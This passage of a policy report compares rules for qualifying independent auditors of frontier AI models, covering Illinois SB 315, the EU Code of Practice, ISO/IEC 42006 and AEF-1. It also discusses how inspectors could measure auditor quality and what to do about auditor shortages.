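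Two less prominent clauses could affect auditors' expertise more than the competence requirement does. A developer may require auditors to read documents at its offices without taking notes or making copies. This would make it hard to consult a biologist elsewhere, so a lead auditor would have a reason to put one on the team. The lead auditor must also sign the audit report, which must list everyone involved, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. If the names aren't redacted, outsiders can look up whether anyone on the team knew biology.

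### What are the proposals for a federal law?

No federal law requires frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, but developers and members of Congress have made several proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two of the developers' proposals. OpenAI's plan includes an evaluator that can't block a model's release. Anthropic proposes a testing system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

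These powers affect how much expertise an evaluator needs. A developer can ignore a false alarm from an evaluator who misunderstood the biology if the evaluator can only advise. But if a failed test stops a release, the same mistake could keep a harmless product off the market for months. The developer would probably challenge the result, and the evaluator would need to know enough to defend it.

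The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside checks on AI. An advisory committee would recommend what qualifications people and organizations should need to be certified to do these checks. The bill would postpone the choice between specialists and generalists, but it would make the committee responsible for advising on it.

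A weak federal law might not replace Illinois's requirements. The Senate's version of SB 315 lets developers follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits under requirements that are substantially equivalent or stricter. (Congress could still override state law explicitly.)

Other states are working on rules for the auditors themselves. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to write standards. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license auditors. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for California's. Officials can use a register to find and remove bad auditors, but it won't help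 developers find good ones until California decides what auditors must know.

### Why does the EU Code favor specialists?

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois.

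The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers to bring in independent external evaluators as well as doing their own tests. To be adequately qualified, these evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk they are evaluating, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to respect commercial secrets.

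The Code also gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation team members: a doctorate or equivalent research experience relevant to the risk, having designed a widely used test for it, or three years of work in a directly relevant field. A virologist with no AI experience could provide knowledge of the risk, but would need colleagues who know how to test models.

The Code ties expertise to each risk, so no single evaluator needs to be an expert in all of them. It names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Larkfield could hire a different organization for each. But the evaluators only test models, and Larkfield would combine their results into an overall judgment of risk. The Code's evaluator requirement therefore covers expertise in each risk, but doesn't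 provide for an independent lead auditor to look for gaps between the tests.

A developer doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the Code's process. It is also exempt if it looks early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The European think tank interface had also proposed a four-week search. A developer that can't find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

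The requirement for "significant" expertise is still vague. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop to help its AI Office develop more detailed requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence.

| Rule | Status | Who must be audited or evaluated | What the auditor must know | Can specialists share the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | The six signatories | Not defined | Apparently, but the accord doesn't address it |
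| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | How to audit, with experience of using experts in frontier-model safety | Yes, and a lead auditor signs |
| Federal proposals | Not law | Mainly leading developers | Not settled | Not settled |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Enacted; standards still to come | These measures regulate auditors, not developers | Not settled | Not settled |
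| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, with exemptions | The particular risk and how to test models | Yes, with different evaluators for different risks |

### Should a certificate list products or specialties?

The EU's system for medical devices is one way to certify expertise. Before a manufacturer can sell a pacemaker in the EU, an approved inspection body has to assess it. National authorities approve each body only for listed types of device, so a body approved only for dental fillings can't certify pacemakers. The staff who review a product need four years' experience with health products, including two with the relevant kind of device or technology. The body can hire outside experts for part of a review, but not for all of it.

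Approving auditors by product works for pacemakers because they belong to a recognizable category. Larkfield's model has customers in health care, hiring and banking, and it might also help someone grow a virus. If regulators approved AI auditors by product, Larkfield would need either one auditor approved for everything or a separate auditor for each use. Separate auditors might each assume that someone else had examined the underlying model. Approval by product would suit a company that makes hospital software from Larkfield's model better than Larkfield itself.

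Brundage and colleagues propose a general credential with specialty endorsements. Every accredited auditor would know the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and some would add endorsements in subjects such as alignment, information security or biosecurity. Organizations could earn accreditation based on their accredited staff and quality management systems. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks.

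Under this scheme, Larkfield's lead auditor would need the general credential, and someone on the team would need each endorsement relevant to Larkfield's risks. That fits frontier developers better, because one model can pose all these risks at once. The scheme would have to require the endorsed biologist to do or review the biology work. Otherwise, a firm could list the biologist without involving them. Endorsements in testing methods should expire quickly, because the tests can be out of date within a year.

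### What do ISO/IEC 42006 and AEF-1 demand?

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to organizations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines companies use to control their AI. Under the general rules for certifiers, the members of an audit team must together have all the necessary skills, and the team may use technical experts who work under an auditor's direction. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on these rules and also requires knowledge of AI and its risks.

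That is a reasonable qualification for checking Larkfield's release forms, but a certifier can meet it without being able to test whether a model would help someone grow a virus. A company with a properly earned certificate could therefore still sell a dangerous model.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals mainly with the conditions under which evaluators work, and an evaluator could meet the requirements listed here without being competent. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, the limits on access and any restrictions on publishing. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, must disclose possible conflicts of interest such as financial dependence, and can't accept payment that depends on the result.

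The two standards therefore complement each other, but neither covers expertise in particular risks. Government institutes may eventually help with this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the EU, offers guidance to third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), though the document isn't a license.

### How could an inspector tell whether AI auditors are good?

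Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors, similar to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and governments would approve its standards. To reduce the risk of industry capture, it would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries.

They suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The inspector could repeat only a few whole audits. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked 20% of readings, but 20% of six audits a year is about one. Repeating part of every audit would provide more evidence. The developer would also have to keep an unchanged copy of the model, since changes to it might give the second auditor a different answer.

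The inspector could then measure how often the two auditors agree. Simple agreement can be misleading if auditors approve nearly everything. Suppose each approves 90 of the same 100 safety claims. If their decisions were unrelated, they would still agree on 82% of the claims on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

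If the auditors agree on 86 claims, κ is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reject only three of the same claims, and each rejects seven that the other approves, a serious problem that the 86% agreement rate alone would hide.

Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the auditors are right, since both may make the same mistakes. An inspector could measure accuracy by planting faults in a test model or a set of records, as accounting researchers do. Telling good auditors from poor ones this way would take many faults. Suppose a good auditor has an 80% chance of finding each fault and a poor one has a 50% chance, independently of the other faults. With ten faults and a pass mark of six, the good auditor passes 97% of the time, but the poor one also passes 38% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 26,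 the good auditor passes 99% of the time and the poor one only 4%.

To check a biosecurity endorsement, an inspector would need roughly 40 biological faults, and another set for cybersecurity. One combined score could hide that an auditor is excellent at finding software flaws but very poor at finding biological ones. Writing realistic faults would also take experts away from auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that measure what they should. The same difficulty would apply to tests of auditors.

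### Could strict requirements leave too few auditors?

Stricter requirements can cause a shortage of approved auditors, as happened with medical devices in the EU. When the EU tightened its rules for inspection bodies, too few of them won approval in time to reassess all the devices already on sale. Largely for that reason, in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028.

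There are already few outside assessors for AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than the available auditors can do well encourages them to cut corners. Auditors may also refuse to examine the riskiest models because a lawsuit could cost them far more than they earn from the audit. The proposed remedy is limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but too much protection could leave nobody liable for a bad audit.

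Letting specialists share the work greatly increases the number of qualified auditors. Suppose there are 40 evaluation organizations, and each has a 50% chance of being competent in each of four risk domains, independently of the others. If one organization must cover all four domains, only 6.25% (0.5⁴) qualify, which is two or three organizations. If two organizations can work together, each domain has a 75% chance of being covered by at least one of them, so about 32% (0.75⁴) of the 780 possible pairs qualify, or roughly 247. The real number of qualified pairs would be smaller because some organizations have conflicts of interest and many have similar skills, but sharing would still make the same standard much easier to meet.

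Training more people would help too. Brundage and colleagues suggest short courses for university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills. New auditors could work under an endorsed auditor before qualifying on their own.

Regulators also have to decide what happens when a developer can't find a qualified auditor. The EU Code excuses the developer, which might tempt some developers not to look hard. The audit clause in the Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 has no exemption, so a developer that finds no suitable auditor in 2028 would have to break the law or hire an unsuitable one. A regulator could instead let the developer use a less experienced auditor for a year, provided that a more experienced one reviews the work and a public note states what the auditor wasn't qualified to check.
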